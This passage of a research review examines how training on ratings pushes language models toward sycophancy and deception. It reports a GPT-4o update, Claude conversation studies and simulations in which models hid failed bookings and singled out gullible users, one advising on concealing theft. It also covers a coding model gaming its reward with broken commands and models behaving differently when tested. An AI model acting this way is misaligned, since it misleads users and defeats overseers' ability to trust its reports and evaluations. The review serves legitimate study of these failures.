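- **Evasion:** where raters mark down an admission of ignorance, models will admit it less often and give more answers that are vague or confidently wrong.
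- **Agreement:** where raters like answers that share the user's view, models will agree more often, including with false claims.
- **Surface signs of quality:** where raters can't easily check the substance, models will produce more of whatever looks like expertise or effort, such as length, lists and technical terms.
- **Tactics fitted to the judge:** models will learn the tastes of the particular raters or reward model that trained them, so a different judge will produce different habits.

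Raters seem to mark down doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that they tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty, although they didn't favour emphatic certainty either. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, including some of the best available, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without these words. When the correct answer contained them, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

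These results directly support the prediction of confident errors, but the evidence for vagueness is more mixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose vague answers much more often than people did, so the reward models may have added this bias themselves.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Fein and colleagues took questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58 per cent.

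Bharadwaj and colleagues examined surface signs in 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training dataset. When only one of two answers contained a formatted list, raters chose that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. If nothing else distinguished the answers, a model that used lists 30 per cent of the time would use them 85 per cent of the time at β = 4. The answers with lists may often have been better for other reasons, so this increase is an upper estimate of the effect of formatting alone.

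In an extreme case, Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on legal questions with a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. The model had to end each answer with a yes or no, which it did 90 per cent of the time before training and 11 per cent afterwards. Its average answer grew from 107 to 193 words, with about ten times as many citations. However, the researchers had limited the length of answers, and most of the trained model's answers reached the limit before giving a verdict, so the model may not have learned to avoid giving one. The researchers also wrote the reward formula themselves, so the experiment shows what happens when only surface signs count, which is not true of human ratings.

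Fein and colleagues' results also suggest that the habits a language model learns will depend on the judge. The oldest reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A language model would learn to write at length if trained against the oldest and briefly if trained against these newer ones. Every reward model also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to answers that resembled the writing of particular language models. Resemblance to any one language model accounted for up to about 16 per cent of the variation in how the answers ranked.

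## Agreement and praise in models trained on ratings

Several experiments show that people tend to rate agreement highly, which is consistent with the prediction that training on ratings makes models more agreeable. There is much less evidence linking those ratings to the behaviour of finished products, because companies rarely publish what they changed in training and how their models behaved afterwards.

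*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as well as raters' preferences. All five assistants judged writing more favorably if the user said they liked it, and often gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it. The assistants also tended to accept the mistake when a user credited a poem to the wrong poet. Those assistants are long out of date, but in 2025 OpenAI released a model with the same fault and then explained in some detail how it had happened.

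### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI gave its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, based on things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of the user.

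Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the new version.

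The user test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI compares versions partly by counting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had just added the same kind of ratings to the training. If the new signal taught the model to please people against their own interests, the change would have shown up in the test as an improvement.

The release reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI saw from early use that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

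OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the shift bigger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The amplification theorem shows how a modest new signal could do this. Suppose the main signal favours correcting a false claim over agreeing with it by 0.5, enough to cut agreement to 5 per cent in the earlier worked example. If thumbs data favour agreement by 0.6, the combined reward favours agreement by 0.1, and the same training produces agreement 39 per cent of the time. The combined reward no longer pushes the model to correct people, even though the main signal is unchanged.

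The episode is good evidence that favourable ratings can accompany sycophancy, because OpenAI saw both in the same model, but it is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's account includes no results for the same update without the thumbs signal, and no measurement of how much more sycophantic the model became. Memory or the newer data could have contributed more than the company thinks.

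### What Claude's users approved of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, is a much larger study of what people approve of in ordinary use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a fairly loose standard because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe).

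The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could harm a user's judgment:

- **Distorted beliefs:** the assistant confirms or supplies a false view of reality.
- **Distorted values:** the user hands moral judgments over to the assistant.
- **Distorted actions:** the user lets the assistant make or carry out personal decisions, for example by sending a partner a message that it wrote.

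The first, distorted beliefs, is the closest to sycophancy. In the severe cases, the assistant confirmed a delusion or gave the user invented information. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

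Most of the distortion came from Claude validating what users already believed, and fabrication was rare. In one group of conversations, people said they were being followed or watched, and Claude told them that ordinary events such as technical glitches confirmed it. These exchanges often ran to 30 or 50 messages, with the user building on each confirmation. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those on software.

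The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of distortion, and the pattern was similar in every subject area.

Ratings were lower when people noticed the harm. Sharma and colleagues also identified conversations in which a distortion had evidently affected the user. Conversations in which users regretted sending a message Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me", got far fewer thumbs up than average. But when users had come to believe something false, approval stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Developers can therefore learn from thumbs-down ratings about advice that backfires while the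 user is still in the conversation, but not about a delusion that the user is pleased to have confirmed.

These ratings are imperfect evidence that people prefer being misled, because each one covered a whole conversation and the user may have approved of something else in it. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker reply. People seeking support may also be easier to please than people who want help fixing a program.

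### Whether the reward model agreed with the users

If thumbs ratings reliably showed what training rewards, a reward model should also prefer the distorting answers. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

1. A Claude model wrote 3,600 invented conversations that gave an assistant an opening to distort the user's judgment, such as a dubious claim to confirm.
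2. The researchers kept the 360 that most often drew such a reply from a model with instructions to give one.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, under no such instructions.
4. Another model marked the answers that would support the distortion, and the reward model picked its favourite from larger and larger sets of drafts.

Stronger selection changed the share of distorting answers little. By the logic of the amplification theorem, this means the reward model scored them about the same as other answers, though users' thumbs ratings suggested it would score them higher.

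This is the most direct test of the prediction on a leading company's own reward model, and it didn't find the amplification that the thumbs ratings implied. Distorting answers stayed about as common as before, although a reward model trained to value honesty might have filtered them out. The measurement was noisy. The model doing the marking sometimes classed the same advice differently depending on whether the answer added a phrase like "but you know best". It also counted a direct answer to a moral question as a distortion, which many people would consider normal help.

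So the company's users and its reward model rated this kind of answer differently. Training directly on users' thumbs ratings would probably produce a more sycophantic model than training with this reward model, which fits OpenAI's suspicion about its own update.

### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is about sycophancy toward users' actions rather than their factual claims. A model can contradict users and still tell them what they want to hear, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with assurance that they did what was right for them. The researchers therefore counted how often a model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

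The study tested eleven models on three sets of messages. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers had endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time. According to the paper's summary, the models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did, but this seems to mean percentage points. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the models were between 38 and 55 points above the human figure, so the average model endorsed the action about 87 per cent of the time.

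The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers used only posts where the forum decided the poster had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. The third set described harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47 per cent of these acts.

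The figures for advice and for harmful acts leave out replies that were neutral or took no clear position. On the requests for advice, a typical model clearly approved or disapproved in only 885 of 3,027 cases. The human advice was also unusually frank, since it came from newspaper columnists and top-voted Reddit comments. A person's friends would probably have been kinder. The Reddit quarrels are the stronger test, because each model had to give a verdict on every post.

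### What agreement did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two GPT-4o chatbots. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

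The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on average after a reply or chat that took their side.

| Experiment | How far they felt in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or a neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

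Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. In it, 75 per cent of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received an approving one.

People liked the version that had this effect. They rated its answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more, and in two of the experiments said they were 13 per cent more likely to come back to it. They didn't seem to realise it was flattering them. They called the agreeable chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as others used those words for the disapproving one.

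In the live chat, people rated the agreeable chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. The margin of error suggests that a randomly chosen person who used the agreeable chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 59 per cent of the time. In the worked example, strong training turned a similar preference, 62 per cent, into 76 per cent agreement. But each person in the live chat saw only one chatbot, and raters who compare two answers side by side might notice the flattery, or might like it even more.

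The comparison also exaggerates how much user approval an honest chatbot would have to give up. The flattering chatbot was compared with one instructed to condemn the user, and people preferred the flattering one by a surprisingly small margin. A tactful chatbot that pointed out the other person's side might have scored as well as either. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. Also, no one independently judged who was right in the disputes discussed in the live chat, so some participants who came away feeling justified may have been right.

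*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), an article in Korean, describes a newer experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart that does include a middle case. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful messages.

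People reacted to the ordinary model almost as they did to the validating one. That suggests it was already rather agreeable, although a merely polite chatbot might have pleased people just as much. The experiment also shows that a company's choice of question affects which chatbot wins, since people enjoyed the validating one more but were more likely to say the challenging one taught them something.

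### Warmth and accuracy

Agreement can also increase when nobody rewards it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and language models and had the model's replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies, using no ratings or reward model.

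Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm models made more mistakes when tested on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task, and warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The paper's summary gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

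The gap grew when the user stated a false belief along with the question, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Even without a false belief, the gap widened from 7.4 points to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In the paper's example, a user says they're feeling down and that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

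Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several simpler causes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so the training hadn't damaged them in general. Their answers were shorter, but that explained little of the increase in errors. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style, and those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Something that came with the warm style therefore caused the extra errors, though the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth.

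The likely explanation is that warmth and agreement go together in the human writing that models learn from. People soften bad news and let a friend's mistakes pass, so a model that learns to sound like a friend also learns to do some of this. If so, ratings could increase sycophancy indirectly. Raters might reward a friendly tone without caring whether the answer agrees with the user, and training would make the model both friendlier and more likely to agree.

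Cheng and colleagues varied the style of a reply separately from its content. People didn't rate warm replies significantly higher for quality, but they did rate approving replies higher. In that experiment, at least, people were rewarding the agreement itself.

### Other possible causes

Ibrahim and colleagues' result suggests that ratings may not be needed to explain sycophancy at all, since models could learn it from human writing. In the 2023 work, too, models showed some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. But imitation can't easily explain why models took the user's side so much more often than human advisers did, unless the models were imitating people much less frank than columnists and Reddit commenters.

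Instructions also have a strong effect. OpenAI reduced the damage from its update within hours by changing the model's instructions, and the two chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' live chat differed only in their instructions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), an earlier version of their paper, reports that telling two of the models to be warm also raised errors, by up to 12 and 14 points when the user held a false belief, although less consistently than training did. Lee mentions a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree cut replies that went along with a delusion by 73.8 per cent. These results show that a developer or user can increase or reduce agreement with a one-sentence instruction, but not why models without one tend to side with the user.

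A chatbot's memory of the user could make sycophancy worse, since it gives the model more opinions to agree with. OpenAI has seen this in some cases but has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. Memory can't be the main cause, because Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in models they tested on single messages.

Sharma and colleagues raise the possibility that people really want to defer to an assistant. Users repeatedly asked Claude for moral verdicts and ready-made messages, and seldom pushed back when they got them. When someone wants comfort after an argument, or would rather not write a difficult email, and the assistant obliges, their thumbs-up accurately reflects that they got what they wanted. Respecting that choice isn't sycophancy unless accuracy or sound judgment suffers.

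That defence works best when people know what they are getting. The participants who praised a flattering chatbot for its objectivity thought they had received an independent opinion. Some of the users who regretted sending Claude's words had been happy with them at first. Both groups sincerely approved of something they had misjudged.

These causes can act together. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o already sided with users against Reddit's verdict, months before the update that added the thumbs signal, so that signal can't fully explain GPT-4o's tendency to agree. More plausibly, models already tend to agree with users before the last stage of training, because they have learned from human writing and earlier rounds of feedback. The ratings and other signals then strengthen or weaken that tendency.

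### Newer models

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, on models that the companies have since replaced several times. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" over the previous Sonnet model.

The same report notes a small rise in what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses, which is consistent with training against flattery sometimes overshooting. A model that finds problems with every plan is no more accurate than one that praises every plan, and it serves a user with a good idea worse than the praising model would.

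Test scores have also become harder to interpret, because newer models often recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examined Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from the automated behaviour tests, the model's internal activity suggested that it thought it was being tested and that this influenced a real choice. The figure for three slightly older Claude models was between 32 and 36 per cent.

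A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would look less sycophantic in tests than it is with the public. As cheema points out, Anthropic has published little about how much this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Records of real conversations, such as those Sharma and colleagues used, avoid most of this problem. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly from about June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rise came from a change in the models, in the users, or only in the kind of user who rates conversations.

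### Flattery then and now

Flattery matters much more for models trained on ratings than it did in the Loebner contests, where it rarely seemed to help. In experiments since 2025, agreement reliably raised people's ratings.

Most of the difference comes from the question people were answering. A contest judge could learn little from agreement about whether a partner was human, but a user who rates advice is judging whether it's good, and most people find advice more convincing when it says they were right. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated a reply higher if they thought a person had written it, but an approving reply influenced them just as much when they knew it came from an AI.

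The judges also had nothing at stake. They chatted for a few minutes about whimsy or martinis, and it mattered little to them whether the program agreed. People now ask chatbots whether to apologise to a sister or leave a husband, and they often badly want a particular answer.

Language models are also better at flattery than Michael Mauldin's contest program, which would have said "me too" to almost any hobby, so its agreement was obviously empty. A modern model can use the details of a quarrel to explain why the user did nothing wrong. Many people took such explanations for considered judgments, probably because they read that way.

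## Hiding errors and steering the people who rate

Users can disagree with a flattering answer, but it is harder for them to object to one whose mistakes are hidden. If people rate such answers highly, training on ratings should make them more common.

### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this prediction with human evaluators on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

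They used small models with seven billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs, which was mostly with two or three simple tests of their own.

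The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, some written before the training and some after, without knowing which were which. For reading, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and their verdicts were not used in the training.

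| Task and reward | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

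Both reading models invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model stuck to its answer and backed it with plausible quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, while the original model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3 per cent of the full set.

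A critique of this work, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attributes much of the effect to how Wen and colleagues set up the training. The code cut the passages so short that, for 86 to 88 per cent of questions, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. When the critics reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

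The critics then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but another of their tests contradicts this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the instructions must also have mattered.

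The critics repeated only the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task, and they didn't use human evaluators. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain that model. According to the critique, Wen explained that judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Real raters often don't see the full text, but the judges in that earlier work had aids such as a tool for checking quotations.

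Wen and colleagues' reading result is therefore good evidence about training in which neither the model nor the reward model can find the right answer, because there is then almost nothing left to reward except a better argument. It is much weaker evidence about training where the answer can be found. Their control fits this interpretation. When they rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

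### Failed bookings and bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied ratings from users instead of paid raters. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely, and repeated these steps:

1. The model talked to simulated users, starting from situations that another language model had written. There were 128,000 of these situations.
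2. A language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.
5. The updated model talked to more simulated users, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising.

The researchers used four settings:

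| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking system fails | To hide the failure |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion in a question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

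The booking setting shows most clearly how ratings can reward a lie. The model could see the booking system's error message, but the user saw only what the model wrote. Users tended to give a low rating if the model mentioned the error, but were pleased if it claimed the booking had gone through, and the conversation ended before anyone could discover there was no ticket. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded within a few rounds of training.

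It also learned to avoid the subject. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The error message may have encouraged this. It included an instruction not to suggest making the booking after an error, which discouraged the model from admitting the problem and offering to try again.

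In the therapy setting, one simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of stealing medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever, described the theft as a temporary loan, and gave advice on hiding it.

The advice setting is the least realistic of the four. Simulated users who did the harmful thing had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the researchers had in effect rewarded bad advice. However, similar behaviour appeared across the settings when they trained three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

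### Singling out 2 per cent of users

Few real people would praise a therapist for encouraging theft. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users rated harmful encouragement low and a minority rated it high. The model saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of the minority suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

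Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice. In one comparison, the researchers gave the same trained model two almost identical accounts of a user's problem, and it behaved well or badly depending on the character traits in the user's profile.

A minority this small can matter because the model can tell who belongs to it. If the model had to treat everyone alike, a harmful reply would raise the average rating only if:

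share of susceptible users × gain in their rating > share of other users × loss in theirs

If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a model that treats all users the same can raise its average rating only if those users' ratings rise by more than 49 times as much as everyone else's fall. A model that recognises susceptible users can raise their ratings without lowering anyone else's.

Follow-up tests, in which half of the users were susceptible, support this explanation. In one, both groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by what they wrote later. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with the others. In another, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to encourage harm in users who liked red but not in those who liked blue, and did so faster than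 with the profiles describing gullible people.

Loebner Prize builders could do little of this, since their programs usually had no information about a judge before the conversation started. Chatbots that store details about their users have much more to work with. Paid raters usually reveal less about themselves than users do, so a model trained on their ratings mostly has to learn tactics that work on raters in general.

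### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two published sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. Even the models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores before and after training did not differ.

The sycophancy tests used requests for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematics, and quiz questions with additions such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Nobody in them claimed to be gullible or asked for help with a failed booking, so a model that would lie about a ticket in those situations could still pass by correcting quiz answers.

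Reading a random sample of conversations could also miss the problem. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a sample of 50 conversations has about a 36 per cent chance of including none of them. A developer would do better to read conversations similar to those where the model earned its high ratings.

Some precautions made the problem harder to see. The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the data in some runs. The therapy model remained almost as harmful but did better on the standard tests. In the booking setting, they used another language model to filter out conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often failed to catch.

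### Simulated users and real ones

The main objection to this work is that Williams and colleagues built the weakness they found into the experiment. Language models played the users, and their instructions made some of them reward harmful replies. The users' profiles gave the trained model a reliable clue to which ones would. The result therefore doesn't prove that real ratings contain the same weakness.

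Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Since 2 per cent was enough, they need to assume only that a small minority of real people give ratings of this kind. They add that repeatedly deploying a possibly harmful model to real users would be expensive and ethically doubtful. They also cite Wen and colleagues' human study, though that support is now weaker. Micah Carroll, who jointly led the simulated-user study, later advised the researchers who wrote the critique.

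The reply is most convincing for the booking setting, because any user, gullible or not, can miss an error that the screen doesn't show. For the reply to work in the therapy setting, susceptible users have to rate often and consistently enough to affect the training, and the model has to be able to recognise them. Claude's users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations that could distort their judgment. This makes the first condition more plausible, but it doesn't show that any model learned to seek out susceptible users.

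Later work has mostly used simulations too. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, cite a growing body of research on the promise of simulated users for training. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, returned to the therapy setting. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the conversations that simulated users found most satisfying, varying the share of users with biased or harmful views, and then tested it separately for deception.

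The model deceived in 27.9 per cent of test cases after training with no biased users. When 10 per cent of users were biased, the rate was 30.5 or 31.1 per cent, depending on the training method. This difference could easily be chance, although Hu and colleagues present it as a noticeable increase. The percentages imply a test of only about 180 cases, so the difference is about five answers. With the first method, the rate reached 36.5 per cent when all users were biased, which is better evidence of an effect.

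Evidence from real users comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how it trains its programming model, Composer, on the way customers respond to it. The company can release an updated version as often as every five hours. Composer found two ways to avoid bad scores:

- **Broken commands:** Composer sends commands to other software, for example to open a file. Cursor had been discarding examples in which such a command was invalid. Composer began to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it.
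- **Clarifying questions:** Part of the score depended on the changes Composer made to a customer's code. It learned to put off risky changes by asking a question, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written.

The second tactic resembles the way ELIZA avoided answers by returning questions. It is hard to spot in any one conversation because a clarifying question is often the right response to a vague request. Cursor noticed it because the share of replies that edited code was falling.

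The company fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward. In a comparison of versions, the training also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1 per cent, so most of what Composer learned may well have been useful. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool because they are trying to get something done. That is reasonable for programmers, who will usually find out when the code doesn't work, but it applies less to someone who wants encouragement to gamble.

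Cursor's account omits how often either tactic occurred. In both cases, Composer exploited the scoring system without needing to mislead customers. These cases show that training on real users can produce evasion, but no one has yet shown a model learning from real people's ratings which of them it can mislead, as models did in the simulations.

### Bluffing when scoring rewards guesses

A model can also learn to hide its ignorance even when no person rates its answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

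Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first replies "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses at them without saying so and gets four right, so it scores 64 and makes 36 false statements. A developer who chooses by score will pick the second model, and training on that score makes a model more likely to guess in the same way. Kalai and colleagues report that most of the leading tests give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

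Adam Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that has only learned to imitate text will also make things up, so scoring can't be the whole cause of such errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, such a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They argue that scoring helps explain why models still make things up after later training.

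Raters add a similar pressure because they tend to mark down doubt, as do the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. *Relying on the Unreliable* also found that models trained with RLHF used more phrases that strengthen a claim than weaken it, while earlier versions without this training did the opposite. Since raters didn't favour emphatic certainty, the extra confidence may be a side effect of removing the doubt.

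Thomas Whalen noticed in 1995 that Loebner judges were more comfortable with a non sequitur than with "I don't know". Contests and modern scoring both penalise admitting ignorance, but they favour different alternatives. A vague or irrelevant reply could leave a contest judge unsure whether the contestant was human, while a specific claim gave the judge something to check. On a test with an answer key, a vague reply earns nothing and a specific guess might be right, so "September 30" is a better bluff than "sometime in autumn". Raters who can't check an answer may reward vague replies or specific guesses.

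### Selected behaviour and intent to deceive

Training selects a behaviour when it makes that behaviour more common because it scored well. To intend to deceive, a model would have to represent a claim as false and make it to get the other person to believe it. Selection can produce deceptive answers without that intent, much as PC Therapist could make convincing typing errors without any idea of what a judge would think of them.

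Williams and colleagues' simulations give strong evidence for selection, since the harmful replies became common during training and were the ones the simulated users rewarded. Jackson and colleagues also describe selection in their account of Composer, although they write that it "figured out" a trick and "deliberately" sent broken commands. A model that had merely become more likely to send broken commands on hard tasks, because its other failures lowered its score, would behave the same way.

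Intent is much harder to establish. The booking model's input included the error message showing that its claim of success was false. That claim was closer to lying than the answers on the reading task in Wen and colleagues' study, where the model usually couldn't have determined the right answer during training and so was bluffing at most. But this doesn't prove that the booking model used the error message to plan a deception.

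The model that treated gullible users differently may have learned only which user descriptions went with which ratings, without understanding who can be fooled. In the favourite-colour test, it used a liking for red just as readily, although liking red has nothing to do with being easy to fool.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often endorsed manipulating or deceiving people, supposedly for their own benefit. In rare cases it included openly harmful motives. This may not be evidence of intent, because the instructions pressed the model hard to explain its motives, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion, but suggested that training had taught the model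 to rationalize whatever had earned high ratings.

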